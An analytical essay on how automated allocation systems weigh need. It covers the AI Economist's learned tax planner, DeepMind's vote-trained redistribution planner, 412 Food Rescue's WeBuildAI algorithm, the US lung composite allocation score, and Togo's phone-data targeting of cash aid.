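The planner's first objective adds up the workers' utilities and weights each by the inverse of the worker's income:

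score = Σ ω_i × u_i, with ω_i proportional to 1/income_i

The exponent on income is 1, compared with 1.4 in the US government's formula, but each extra coin already adds less utility the more coins a worker has. With the weights held fixed, an extra coin therefore counts 2.35 times as much for a worker with half as many coins as another, not far from the government's 2.64. Zheng and colleagues call this objective utilitarian, although a utilitarian would normally give everyone's utility the same weight. They also describe the weights as based on income before tax in one place and on coins held in another. If the weights are based on income before tax, a subsidy of any size leaves a poor worker's weight unchanged.

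The second objective is equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins, and equality is

1 − N/(N−1) × Gini coefficient

for N workers, which is 1 if everyone has the same amount and 0 if one worker has everything. For A, B and C, with $1,400, $1,800 and $3,000, the total is $6,200 and equality is 0.742, so the score is 4,600.

The formula simplifies to a weighted sum of incomes. With three workers, the weights from lowest income to highest are 2, 1 and 0. With four, they are 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0. The score is therefore a generalized Gini function with no weight on the richest worker. A coin that this worker earns and keeps adds nothing to the score, so the worker's earnings raise it only if others get some of them through taxes or trade. The objective also leaves out effort, so a planner could raise its score by making people work themselves to exhaustion.

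The two objectives can disagree about which policy is better. Suppose one policy leaves three workers with 10, 40 and 100 coins, and another leaves them with 15, 28 and 60. These are the scores if effort is ignored and the weights depend on coins held:

| Objective | 10, 40 and 100 | 15, 28 and 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Total coins | 150 | 103 |
| Equality × productivity | 60 | 58 |
| Utility weighted by inverse income | 11.8 | 13.9 |

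The second policy gives the poorest worker 5 more coins and the middle worker 12 fewer. Under equality times productivity, the poorest worker's coins count double, which isn't enough for the gain to make up for the loss, but weighting by inverse income favours the poorest worker more strongly.

The same thing happened in the simulations. Saez's taxes always scored higher than US federal taxes on inverse-income weighting, but US federal taxes often scored higher on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers. A government would have to choose an objective before it could decide which of these two tax systems was better.

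### The taxes and what they achieved

Zheng and colleagues compared their planner with a free market without taxes, with the US federal rates of 2018, which rise from 10% to 37%, and with Saez's formula. The formula sets the tax rate at each income as

rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

*G* is the average weight that the objective gives to people above that income, and *a* describes how quickly the number of people falls as income rises. The elasticity *e* measures how strongly people's earnings respond to tax. With *G* at 0.4 and *a* at 2, the rate is 26% if *e* is 0.87 and 9% if *e* is 3.

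Those two elasticities come from the simulation. A standard statistical estimate gave about 0.87, but Saez's formula performed best when the researchers set e to about 3. In 2020 they used a statistical estimate, and their planner beat the formula by 16% on equality times productivity. In 2021 they gave the formula the value that worked best for it, and the gain in the basic version was 12%. The stronger competition may explain part of the difference, though other details of the experiment also changed. These are the planner's gains over Saez's formula in 2021, on the map that both group sizes shared:

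| Objective | 4 workers | 10 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Utility weighted by inverse income | 8% | 2% |
| Equality × productivity | 12% | 8.6% |

The free market always had the highest productivity and the lowest equality. In the 2020 experiments, compared with the free market, the planner's taxes raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%.

The 2021 planner produced an odd tax schedule. With four workers, it set its highest rates on income between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest on the brackets on either side, from 9 to 39 and from 160 to 510. The pattern differed on other maps, and Zheng and colleagues write that they cannot explain the schedules intuitively. The only reason they could give a taxpayer for the drop in the rate at 160 coins is that the schedule scored well in a simulation.

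The best rates are hard to explain partly because workers affect each other through trade. When the rate on income between 204 and 510 coins went up, the most skilled worker, who paid the higher rate, bought less wood and stone, and prices fell. The two least skilled workers therefore earned less, even though neither ever earned enough to pay that rate. Saez's formula leaves out this effect because it treats people's responses to taxes as independent. A designer who wants to help the poor by taxing the rich has to allow for it.

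The planner could change its tax rates every year based on its observations, but doing so doesn't seem to have improved its performance. Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legislative Models*, replaced all of the planner's observations with constant values, and it performed just as well. A fixed tax schedule would therefore probably have been enough, without any information about who was poor in a given year.

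### How the workers avoided tax

The workers learned to pay less tax by earning a lot in some years and little in others. For example, a tax might take 10% of the first 40 coins, 60% of income between 40 and 160, and 10% of anything above that. A worker who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 76 each year, or 152 in total. If the same worker earns nothing in the first year and 320 in the second, the total tax is 92 coins. A builder could do this by stocking up on materials in one year and building in the next.

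Workers can lower their tax by earning everything in one year because the planner's rate falls at higher incomes. Under the US federal schedule, where rates only rise, this would increase their tax, and Zheng and colleagues did not observe workers doing it. Their planner had the highest scores even though its workers avoided tax. A tax on average income over several years would have removed the advantage, but the planner could change only the rates.

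### A game about sharing a common fund

Koster and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind, wanted to avoid choosing a formula for justice themselves. They used a game in which four people play for real money over ten rounds. In each round, the head player receives 10 coins and the three tail players all receive the same amount, which is 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins depending on the group. The roles are random, so nobody has earned a better start.

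Each player keeps some coins and puts the rest into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among the players. If the rule divides it equally, a player who puts in one coin gets 0.4 back, and so does everyone else. The giver loses 0.6 coins although the group as a whole gains 0.6, so each player does best by letting the others pay.

The researchers compared three familiar rules:

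1. Strict egalitarian: everyone gets an equal share of the fund.
2. Libertarian: everyone gets back 1.6 times what they put in.
3. Liberal egalitarian: shares are in proportion to the fraction of their coins that people put in. Someone who gives 2 coins out of 2 gets twice as much as someone who gives 5 out of 10.

If the head player gives 5 of 10 coins and each tail player gives 2 of 2, the fund grows from 11 to 17.6 coins.

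| Rule | Head player's share | Each tail player's share | Head player ends with | Each tail player ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 | 9.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 | 13.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 |

The liberal egalitarian rule is the best of the three for the tail players as long as the head player contributes. But the head player keeps 10 coins by giving nothing and ends with only 6.4 if all players give everything. When people played under this rule, tail players quickly learned to give more but head players didn't, which left less to share.

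### How votes became a training signal

Reinforcement learning needs far more games than people can play, so Koster and colleagues trained the planner mostly on imitations of people:

1. They collected games from more than 4,000 earlier participants and trained neural networks to predict how much a person would contribute next.
2. They added a formula for how these virtual players vote. It compares what a player received under two rules, divided by the number of coins the player started with.
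3. The planner proposed a way of dividing the fund. Virtual players played one game under its rule and one under the liberal egalitarian rule, and the planner's reward was the expected number of votes it won.
4. New people played and voted. The researchers used the results to improve the virtual players, and then repeated the process.

They trained against the liberal egalitarian rule because it had won a tournament of simple rules among the virtual players.

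The voting formula divides by starting coins, so it has a built-in income weight. One extra coin does as much to win over a player who started with 2 coins as five extra coins do for a player who started with 10. The planner therefore had a reason to favour poorer players before it counted any votes. Koster and colleagues based the formula on their earlier games, in which dividing by starting coins predicted votes best. In the final experiments, however, the statistical evidence was stronger for the plain number of coins in two of four comparisons, so the factor of five may be too large.

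### Results of the votes

In the main experiment, 2,508 people played under the planner's rule and one of the three rival rules, then voted for the one they wanted to play again. The planner's rule won 66.2% of the votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule. The table gives the planner's percentage of the vote for each set of starting coins.

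| Starting coins | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 56.8 | 62.1 | 43.5 |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 70.3 | 66.6 | 51.8 |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 62.8 | 58.3 | 58.2 |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 68.8 | 57.5 | 51.1 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 70.7 | 59.9 | 64.5 |

The AI planner's rule lost only one of the fifteen contests, with 43.5% of the vote, but that contest had the greatest inequality and the strongest rival. Koster and colleagues combine the two most unequal groups, which gives 47.4%, and report no reliable difference between the rules. That is a fair reading of the combined figure, but it hides the lower share in the most unequal group. The case for letting the planner choose is therefore weakest when inequality is greatest, which is also when redistribution matters most.

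The planner's rule also beat human referees, winning 63.3% of the votes. The referees were 61 former players, whom the researchers trained for up to an hour and paid £2 for each vote they won. They divided the fund in groups where the head player started with 10 coins and the three tail players with 4 each. The referees were more reluctant to give the head player a small share, and they gave tail players too little credit for contributing a large fraction of their coins.

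### What the rule rewards

The rule the planner found resembles the liberal egalitarian one, because it pays players according to the share of their coins they give. But a player who gives less than about half gets almost nothing back. A tail player with 2 coins reaches that level by giving 1, while the head player has to give 5. This punishes free riders and gives the head player a reason to contribute.

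The rule corrects for an unlucky start, but it doesn't respond to need. A player who has 2 coins and contributes neither gets almost nothing, however poor they are. This seems fair in the game, because everyone can afford to give half. Outside the game, someone may need both coins for rent, or may be too ill to contribute. Such a person would have the strongest claim under a rule based on need, but this rule would give them almost nothing.

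### If the people in need are a minority

In the earlier vote among software agents, B and C outvoted A on how much need should count. Koster and colleagues accept that their method could lead to the same result, a "tyranny of the majority". They say the problem is less acute in their game because the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged, as in real income distributions. They add that a designer could change the planner's objective to protect particular groups, but they neither recommend this nor argue against it.

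The first reply works for income, because most people earn less than the average, but not for needs that only a few people have. Koster and colleagues never tested a group with one poor player and three rich ones. In such a group, the voting formula would make the poor player's vote easy to win, but it would be only one of four. Once the planner had secured that vote, helping the player further would gain no more votes, even if the player was still in great need.

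Another experiment suggests why the rich minority did fairly well. Koster and colleagues trained a second planner on virtual players who maximise their own winnings. When starting coins were unequal, it learned to pay mostly the three tail players, which seems an easy way to win a majority vote. With real people, the head player soon stopped contributing, everyone ended up poorer, and 57.2% of voters across all groups preferred the original rule. The head player was protected because the others wanted their contributions. A minority of people in need usually has little to withhold, so a planner could neglect them without losing much.

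The second reply is better, but it still requires someone to make the choice that voting was supposed to replace, as does setting a minimum weight for need in the software agents' vote. A vote between two rules helps little with that choice, because it records which rule people prefer but not how much depends on it. A designer learns more by asking those affected to weigh one person's large need against several people's small gains.

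The researchers also designed the game, chose the rival rules and gave each player one vote, without putting these decisions to the players. Koster and colleagues describe their control over these decisions as a safeguard. They do not want AI to govern, and they think elected people should decide whether to adopt any rule the method finds.

### Simulated people and real people

Both planners learned mostly from simulated people, who may not behave like real ones. In Koster and colleagues' most unequal groups, virtual players gave the planner's rule 51.3% of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule, but real people gave it 43.5%. In the groups with equal starting coins, virtual players gave it 51.9% and real people 64.5%. The researchers discovered these errors because they held real votes, and they would have missed them if they had put the planner into use straight after simulation.

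Zheng and colleagues claim that their method avoids the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's point that past data don't show how people will behave under a new policy. This is true only if the simulated workers adapt to taxes as people would. In 2020 the researchers tested this with paid participants in the United States, who played a version of the building game under all four tax systems. The researchers turned off trading because no interface for it was easy enough to use, and they scaled the tax brackets down by a factor of three because people earned less than the simulated workers. Participants also blocked each other's way to wood and stone or trapped each other in corners, which the simulated workers had not learned to do.

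In the trial with human participants, the planner's taxes did about as well as Saez's on equality times productivity, the objective the planner had been trained to maximise. In simulation they had done 16% better. They beat all three alternatives on social welfare weighted by inverse income. This is encouraging, because nobody had adjusted the schedule to human behaviour beyond scaling the brackets. But the trial left out trade, which had been an important source of income for poorer workers in the simulation.

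The simulation also treats need very simply. All the workers value coins and dislike effort in the same way, and none falls ill or has children to support. A worker with few coins is badly off by definition, so the planner never has to distinguish between people with the same income but different needs. Zheng and colleagues say that their results are not ready to be used as real policy. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) cautions more generally that these methods depend on accurate simulators and can settle on a poor policy without any sign of failure.

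### Later planners

Later researchers have changed the planner, the simulated people and the source of the objective. Gasztowtt and colleagues replaced the trained planner with a language model. They give it a description of the situation and the results of each policy it has tried, and it proposes the next one. In three simulated problems where agents do badly unless something makes them cooperate, two small models from 2024 found good policies in far fewer trials than the AI Economist and four other methods. But the planner's score in this framework is usually the sum of everyone's rewards, which gives no extra weight to the worst off.

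*LLM Economist* (2025) uses language models for the workers as well. Each worker is given an invented biography, such as that of an entrepreneur who dislikes redistribution or a public servant who is content with moderate taxes. The worker decides how much to work, and its utility combines the value of its income with a language model's estimate of how satisfied that person would be. After each tax year the planner proposes a new tax schedule. These workers differ in more ways than the AI Economist's builders, but whoever writes the biographies decides how many workers object to redistribution. A language model's portrayal of how a nurse or a shopkeeper responds to tax may also be a stereotype, so it needs the same comparison with real people that Koster and colleagues made.

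Some newer work keeps the original economy and its objective. *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (2026) extends learned taxation to several groups, and *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) tests a new planner in the AI Economist's world, measuring overall welfare as equality times productivity. One rival method in that test tried to increase equality but reduced productivity so much that it scored worse on this measure. Someone who gives equality more weight than the product does could prefer the rival based on the same results.

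*Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) uses no central planner. A program learns from comparisons of group outcomes to predict which outcomes are better, then uses its predictions to reward each agent during training. The agents still make their own decisions, and their environment doesn't need a tax. The comparisons replace the welfare formula, so whoever makes them decides how much one agent's poverty counts against a gain for the rest.

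## Food donations and donor lungs: weights chosen by asking people

A designer can set weights by asking people to choose between particular recipients, then working out which weights would produce the same choices. This method, called elicitation, differs from that of Koster and colleagues, who put complete rules to a vote. A food charity in Pittsburgh tried elicitation for allocating surplus food, and the network that allocates donor lungs in the United States used a related method for its scoring formula.

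### From choices to weights

Suppose a charity has a van full of bread and scores each food pantry by the poverty rate in its neighbourhood and the driving time from the donor:

score = w_p × poverty rate − w_t × minutes

A volunteer who has never thought about w_p or w_t answers three questions.

| Poorer pantry | Nearer pantry | Volunteer picks | One point of poverty is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
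| 40% poverty, 30 minutes | 20% poverty, 10 minutes | Poorer | More than 1 minute |
| 30% poverty, 40 minutes | 20% poverty, 10 minutes | Nearer | Less than 3 minutes |
| 35% poverty, 40 minutes | 20% poverty, 10 minutes | Poorer | More than 2 minutes |

So w_p is between two and three times w_t, and more questions would narrow the range. Doubling both weights would not change any ranking.

Real people contradict themselves, so researchers usually fit a formula for the probability of each choice, such as

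P(picks X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of X − score of Y))

With weights of 0.1 per point of poverty and 0.04 per minute, the poorer pantry in the third question scores 0.3 higher than the other, and the formula predicts that the volunteer picks it 57% of the time. A computer searches for the weights that make the volunteer's actual answers most probable. The method can only find weights for the formula it starts with, so if the volunteer would refuse any drive of more than an hour, however poor the neighbourhood, no value of w_t will reproduce that rule.

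In the analytic hierarchy process, respondents compare criteria instead of pantries, and say how much more one criterion matters than another. Suppose a respondent says that a patient's urgency matters twice as much as expected survival, survival twice as much as short travel, and urgency three times as much as short travel. These answers are inconsistent, because the first two imply that urgency matters four times as much as short travel. The method calculates compromise weights of 54% for urgency, 30% for survival and 16% for short travel.

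These questions are quicker to answer, but "twice as much" is vague unless respondents know how large a difference in urgency and how long a journey they are comparing. The volunteer's questions specified both.

### A charity's food deliveries

412 Food Rescue collects surplus food from shops and other donors, and volunteers drive it to organisations such as food pantries. A staff dispatcher decides where each load goes. *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services* (Lee, Kim and Lizarondo) considers how an algorithm could make such decisions fairly and keep people motivated. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues later built such an algorithm with a small group of the charity's donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff, and described it in *WeBuildAI* (2019).

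Participants weighed features including the poverty rate, median income and access to fresh food in the neighbourhood an organisation serves, as well as travel time and how much the organisation had already received. Poverty rate and median income largely measure the same thing, so someone who gives each a weight of 20% may not realise that neighbourhood poverty then makes up about 40% of the score.

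Each participant chose between pairs of imaginary recipients, and a program fitted weights to the answers. Participants also wrote their own scoring rule, then picked whichever of the two represented them better. *WeBuildAI* found that they felt confident in the result.

When a donation comes in, each participant's model ranks the possible recipients. A Borda count, the points system used in the software agents' vote, then combines the rankings, with some groups' votes counting more than others. Participants were asked how to divide the voting power, and on average they gave nearly half to the charity's staff and the least to donors.

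Lee and colleagues could have averaged everyone's weights instead. One person with extreme weights can shift an average a long way, but in a Borda count that person's model supplies only one ranking. As in the agents' vote, though, rankings leave out how large the differences between recipients are. Arrow's theorem also rules out any method of combining rankings that meets every reasonable condition.

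Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on past donations and compared its choices with the dispatchers'. The algorithm sent more of the food to poor neighbourhoods with little access to fresh food, and spread donations more evenly, without much longer drives. The dispatchers had apparently been passing over poor areas that were no harder to reach. *WeBuildAI* also reports that building the models exposed inconsistencies in how the charity's staff made decisions.

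A comparison on past data favours the algorithm in one respect, because none of its chosen recipients had to accept the food. A dispatcher may know that a pantry has a broken fridge or closes on Fridays, which the algorithm's features don't include. The tool therefore recommends recipients and leaves the final choice to the dispatcher. Lee and colleagues present the project as a demonstration of feasibility, which is weaker evidence than a record of daily use.

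### How the lung score works

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for allocating donated organs in the United States. Until 2023 it sorted lung candidates into groups, such as those who had the donor's blood type and were within 250 nautical miles, and ranked them within each group. Miller and Alcorn (2021) point out in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, the paper that proposed the present system, that a candidate 251 miles away with a compatible blood type could not pass one 249 miles away with an identical type, even if the more distant candidate was much sicker.

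Since 9 March 2023, each candidate has had a single score out of 100 for each set of lungs, and the highest scorer is offered them first. The formula multiplies the candidate's rating on each criterion, from 0% to 100%, by that criterion's weight and adds up the results. The table shows the original weights, the ones in force since May 2026, and two invented patients from *A Guide to Calculating the Lung Composite Allocation Score* by the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN.

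| Goal | Weight in 2023 | Weight now | 16-year-old | 69-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 25 | 23.6 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| Expected survival after transplant | 25 | 23.6 | 21.3 | 16.4 |
| Biological disadvantage | 15 | 14.2 | 14.1 | 3.4 |
| Patient access | 25 | 23.6 | 18.9 | 4.7 |
| Placement efficiency | 10 | 15 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 67.6 | 40.7 |

Biological disadvantage covers blood type, height and antibodies that would attack many donors' organs. Patient access gives 18.9 points to anyone who joined the list before turning 18 and 4.7 to anyone who once donated an organ. Placement efficiency gives more points to patients who are closer to the donor.

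Urgency is the closest of the five to need. Without a transplant, the 69-year-old can expect to live 200 days of the next year and the 16-year-old 347, yet the 16-year-old is 27 points ahead. Age and expected survival explain part of the lead, but the teenager is also very short and has antibodies against almost every donor, so another suitable pair of lungs may not come for a long time.

### How OPTN chose the weights

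Analysts first estimated the weights implicit in the old rules. Proximity to the donor had a weight of 81%, medical priority 10%, blood type 5% and age 4%.

OPTN then ran a survey using the analytic hierarchy process, and 196 people responded. Miller and Alcorn report that respondents ranked children, survival before and after transplant, and patients who are biologically hard to match near the top. Efficiency and past donation ranked low, except among people connected with the organisations that recover organs. This ranking was almost the reverse of the one in the old rules.

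OPTN's lung committee, made up of transplant specialists and community representatives, treated the survey as a starting point. According to Miller and Alcorn, respondents gave biology about 40% of the weight, and the committee settled on 15%. It used simulations to compare other settings, including these:

| Rules | Deaths on the waiting list | Died within two years of transplant | Median distance (nautical miles) |
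|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 435 | 23.4% | 195 |
| Urgency and survival equal, efficiency 10% | 260 | 23.4% | 353 |
| Urgency and survival equal, efficiency 15% | 269 | 23.6% | 283 |
| Urgency and survival equal, efficiency 20% | 280 | 24.1% | 236 |
| Urgency twice survival, efficiency 10% | 231 | 23.7% | 345 |

The committee chose the second row, although the last row looks better on these two measures, with 29 fewer deaths on the waiting list and a death rate after transplant only about a quarter of a percentage point higher. But survey respondents had favoured equal weights, and neither measure counts the years a recipient lives beyond the second year after transplant. Someone who gives priority to the worst off could reasonably have chosen the last row.

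### Why a weight needs a scale

The effect of a weight of 23.6 for urgency depends on what someone chooses ratings of 0% and 100% to mean. Suppose candidates D and E differ only in that D would live 100 days less without a transplant and E would live 400 days longer after one. If the urgency rating rose linearly from 0% for someone who would live the whole year to 100% for someone with no days left, D's extra urgency would be worth 100/365 of 23.6, or 6.5 points. Expected survival after a transplant is measured over five years, so E's extra 400 days would be worth 400/1,826 of 23.6, or 5.2 points, and D would get the lungs.

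If the urgency scale is stretched to two years, its weight is still 23.6, but D's 100 days are worth only 3.2 points, and E gets the lungs. The change of scale halves the influence of urgency, but a reader couldn't tell that from the list of weights.

OPTN's actual urgency scale is a curve. If d is the number of days that a candidate can expect to live during the next year without a transplant,

rating = (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24

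The two criteria have the same weight for every patient, but the number of points a lost day adds depends on how long the patient is likely to live without a transplant. For someone with almost no time left, having one day less adds about 0.22 points, 17 times as much as an extra day of life after the transplant. For someone almost sure to live out the year, it adds less than 0.01 points, about two thirds as much as an extra day after the transplant.

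Miller and Alcorn defend the curve by arguing that a person who can wait four days loses a quarter of their remaining time when they lose a day, while a person who can wait 100 days loses a hundredth. Taken literally, this makes a day worth 25 times as much to the first person as to the second, as it would be on the curved welfare function with η at 1. On OPTN's curve, it is worth only 2.3 times as much. The constant 25 in the curve's formula sets the steepness, much as η does, and it can't be determined from a survey about the relative importance of urgency and survival.

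The committee first planned to count only survival in the first year after transplant, but about 90% of recipients live that long, so most candidates would have had nearly the same rating and the criterion would rarely have changed their order. Extending the scale to five years made the ratings differ more. Nearly a quarter of the score depends on the five-year survival forecast, which is rather weak. Given two patients, the five-year model correctly predicts which will live longer about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The one-year model does about as well, at 61%.

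The 81% for proximity under the old rules also depends on the longest distance in the data. The analysts measured a factor's importance by the most it could change a candidate's score, and the distances ran up to 4,415 nautical miles. If the longest had been 1,000 miles, the same calculation would have given proximity 48%.

One way to check a set of weights is to convert it into choices between pairs. The lung committee asked how much more urgent an adult would have to be to rank above a child. Under the current formula, if the child would almost certainly live out the year and the two are otherwise equal, the adult ranks higher only with about 24 days or less to live. Respondents can judge that much more easily than a weight of 18.9.

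### The correction for blood type O

Candidates of any blood type can receive lungs from a type O donor, but type O candidates can receive only type O lungs, which come from about half of donors. The old rules generally put candidates with the donor's own blood type first, which gave type O candidates priority for type O lungs. As OPTN (2023) explains, the new score replaced that priority with points based on how hard it is to find a compatible donor for the candidate.

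Blood type had a weight of 5, but its rating came from the same steep curve as the ratings for height and antibodies. With p as the proportion of donors who are incompatible,

rating = (100^p − 1) / 99

For a type O candidate, p is about 0.5, which gives a rating of 9%, or 0.455 points out of 5. No blood type could score higher, so more than nine tenths of the points could never be awarded. The committee knew that type O candidates would get less than half the points and accepted this for consistency. A type O candidate and a candidate with antibodies against half of all donors would receive the same score.

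The two situations are less alike than the curve implies. Type O candidates can use only donors whom everyone else can use too, so they face more competition for each donor. Under the original score, a type O candidate had 0.41 points more than an otherwise identical type A candidate, a gap the type A candidate could close with 30 more days of expected survival over five years. Type O patients then received transplants less often. In a comment on HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, Neeraj Sinha, who works for an OPTN member institution, attributes the fall to the loss of priority for identical blood types, which he says the simulations had underestimated.

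In September 2023, OPTN approved a new scale. The figures come from *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, 2025).

| Blood type | Points before | Points after |
|---|---|---|
| O | 0.455 | 5 |
| B | 0.244 | 2.238 |
| A | 0.046 | 0.303 |
| AB | 0 | 0 |

The weight stayed at 5, but type O's lead over type A grew from the equivalent of 30 days of expected survival to 343 days.

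Deaths on the waiting list among type O candidates fell from 3.6% to 3.2% after adjustment for other differences, although the margins of error overlap. Lyden also estimates that if the corrected scale had applied from the start, type O candidates would have received about 58 more transplants and about 5 fewer of them would have died waiting. The total number of deaths would have stayed at roughly 105, so on this estimate the correction made the distribution fairer between blood types by shifting a few deaths from type O candidates to others.

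### Results for all candidates

A review of the early evidence, *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), finds that under the composite score, candidates received transplants at a higher rate, fewer died waiting, and short-term survival after transplant did not get worse. The simulations had predicted the fall in deaths. Access also seems to have improved for short candidates and women.

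These studies mostly compare the years before and after March 2023, and other things also changed in that time. A transplant doctor who commented on HRSA's page mentions new technology and a growing number of donors whose hearts had stopped. Both could raise transplant rates under any scoring rule, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement came from the score.

### Who was asked and who was not

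OPTN advertised its survey on its website, at regional meetings, and by email through professional societies and patient organisations. The 196 respondents chose to take part, and many presumably had a professional interest. The groups disagreed, so the average weight depends on how many people from each group replied, even if nobody's opinion changes. For example, if people from organ-recovery organisations gave efficiency 20% and everyone else gave it 5%, the average would be 8% if the first group made up a fifth of respondents and 12.5% if it made up half.

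Lee and colleagues dealt with this problem more openly, by fixing how much each group's votes counted regardless of its size. Somebody still had to decide what the groups were and whom to invite. Giving the staff nearly half the votes is defensible because they know the work and answer for the results, but it also gives the most power to the people whose past decisions the algorithm was supposed to improve.

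The lung weights were then changed without any such exercise. In October 2025 HRSA found that a rise in organs going to patients out of ranking order had coincided with the new lung policy. The next month OPTN's board voted 30 to 2 to raise the weight on efficiency from 10% to 15% and shrink every other weight in proportion. According to OPTN (2025), the lung committee was unanimously uncomfortable with a change because the problem was already receding. It supported 15% only as the most responsible option if the board insisted on acting. In the committee's modelling, deaths on the waiting list rose once efficiency went above 15%, and short candidates were still sensitive to the change at 15%.

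The board also replaced the distance scale, which may matter more than the five extra points. On the new scale, a candidate loses at most 2.25 points over the first 400 nautical miles and another 9 between 400 and 1,000. To make up those 9 points, the more distant candidate needs about 700 more days of expected survival. This will probably disadvantage candidates in places with few donors nearby. A study of 3,917 candidates, reported by RT Magazine, found fewer donor lungs effectively available in the western United States than in parts of the Midwest and South.

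Sinha objects that the board reduced type O's points again, two years after OPTN recognised that they were too low. But every weight except efficiency fell by the same proportion, so type O's lead over type A counts for less only relative to distance, and is still worth 343 days of expected survival.

The Lung Transplant Foundation's *Understanding Recent Lung Allocation Policy Updates* includes a February 2026 letter in which the foundation and 17 other patient groups asked when the public could comment. The new weights took effect on 7 May 2026, and the foundation told its supporters that they had until 3 July to respond. The change lapses after twelve months unless the board adopts it permanently, so the comments may still have some influence. But the new weights already applied to patients who needed distant lungs in May, before the comment period ended.

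Consultation can also miss people whom the criteria disadvantage. Two directors of a Florida transplant programme, Haytham Elgharably and Satish Chandrashekaran, told HRSA that the weight on five-year survival already works against older patients with scarred lungs, who are unlikely to live as long as younger recipients but still gain a lot from a transplant. Most people will say yes if a survey asks whether long-term survival matters, but some of them might answer differently if asked to choose between a 68-year-old with two months to live and a 40-year-old with ten months.

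Both systems leave out people who never become candidates. Sinha points out that the lung score covers only patients on the waiting list, so it has no effect on whether a local doctor refers someone in time. In Pittsburgh, the algorithm chooses among organisations that already work with the charity, so it does not consider hungry households that none of them reach.

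## Finding out who is in need from phone data

An agent has to find households that no clinic or food pantry has on its list before it can help them. According to *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps*, central governments often lack recent and reliable data on how each family lives. They therefore rely on a proxy, something observable that indicates need. In 2020, Togo used mobile phone records as a proxy to decide who received emergency cash.

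### How Togo chose its recipients

The government launched the cash programme, Novissi, in April 2020, when lockdowns had stopped many people from working. It had no register of household incomes, and its last census, from 2011, did not record wealth. The government first paid informal workers in and around the capital, using a voter register that listed occupations (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022, *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*).

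Aiken and colleagues helped to design a second phase for the countryside, which the government ran with the charity GiveDirectly. It had two steps:

1. The government used wealth estimates from satellite images to pick the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest districts.
2. The researchers surveyed 8,915 phone subscribers in those areas and trained a model to predict how poor each one was from about a thousand measures of phone use. The programme then paid the registered people whom the model ranked poorest. The budget covered 29% of them.

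The most useful measures included where people made calls, how much they called at night, and how they used mobile data and mobile money. Predictions from location alone correlated at 0.35 with surveyed poverty, compared with 0.41 for predictions from all the measures together, so much of the model's accuracy came from identifying poor districts.

The researchers could not collect each household's spending over the phone, so they estimated it with a proxy means test, a formula based on 12 facts such as what a household owns. The formula explained about 48% of the variation in spending. The researchers trained the phone model to predict these estimates, and in the rural evaluation they tested it against estimates from the same formula.

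### How many poor people the model missed

Aiken and colleagues compared the model with other ways of choosing the same number of recipients. They counted the poorest 29% as poor, so a perfect method would have paid all of them and nobody else. The table gives the percentage of these people that each method would have missed, first in the rural programme and then in a simulated national one. They judged the national simulation by surveyed spending.

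| Method | Rural programme | National simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Phone model | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest prefectures (large districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons (small districts) | 67% | 52% |
| Informal workers, as in the first phase | 78% | 76% |
| Poorest occupation (farm workers) | 59% | 48% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Full register with a proxy means test | No data | 37% |
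| Lottery | 70% | 71% |

In the rural programme, the phone model identified 47 of every 100 poor people, compared with 30 for a lottery and 41 for the best alternative. Nationally, paying farm workers would have done slightly better than the model, without phone records. Togo did not have a full register, and the 37% reported for one probably overstates how well it would work, because the researchers fitted the formula to the same survey they tested it on. Formulas used in practice go out of date, and so do phone models. When the model or the phone records were about 18 months old, the share of recipients who were actually poor fell by 10–14%, nearly as much as the model had gained over targeting by district.

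Every mistake also counts equally in these percentages. The cutoff was about $1.18 a day, so paying someone who lives on $1.20 is as much an error as paying someone who lives on $5. About three quarters of the people in the rural survey were below the international poverty line of $1.90, so many of the "wrong" recipients were very poor too. If need is a shortfall, the share of the total shortfall that each method fills would be a more informative measure.

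### People who never got a score

The comparison covers only people with an active phone. To receive money, a person also had to have a voter card, hear about the programme, and register through a phone menu, which took four attempts on average. Only about 40% of eligible people tried to register, and 72% of those eventually succeeded. Registration therefore excluded a larger share of people than the model's errors did.

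Requiring a phone also disadvantages the poorest. In the national survey, households that gave a phone number consumed $2.56 per person a day on average, and the rest consumed $1.75. In rural areas 71% of men owned a phone, but only 33% of women did. Aiken and colleagues found that the model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, but they could check this only for households with phone records. Several people could register on one phone with separate SIM cards, which must have helped some women. Still, most rural women would have to borrow a phone to join the programme, and a model that treats subscribers fairly does not remove that barrier.

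### Paying people to look rich

Novissi's phone-based rule was new, so people had little time to learn how to beat it, but they would have plenty in a permanent programme. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, cite a study from Indonesia in which a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to underreport owning one by 16% in a later survey. In Colombia, after local officials learned the eligibility formula, manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

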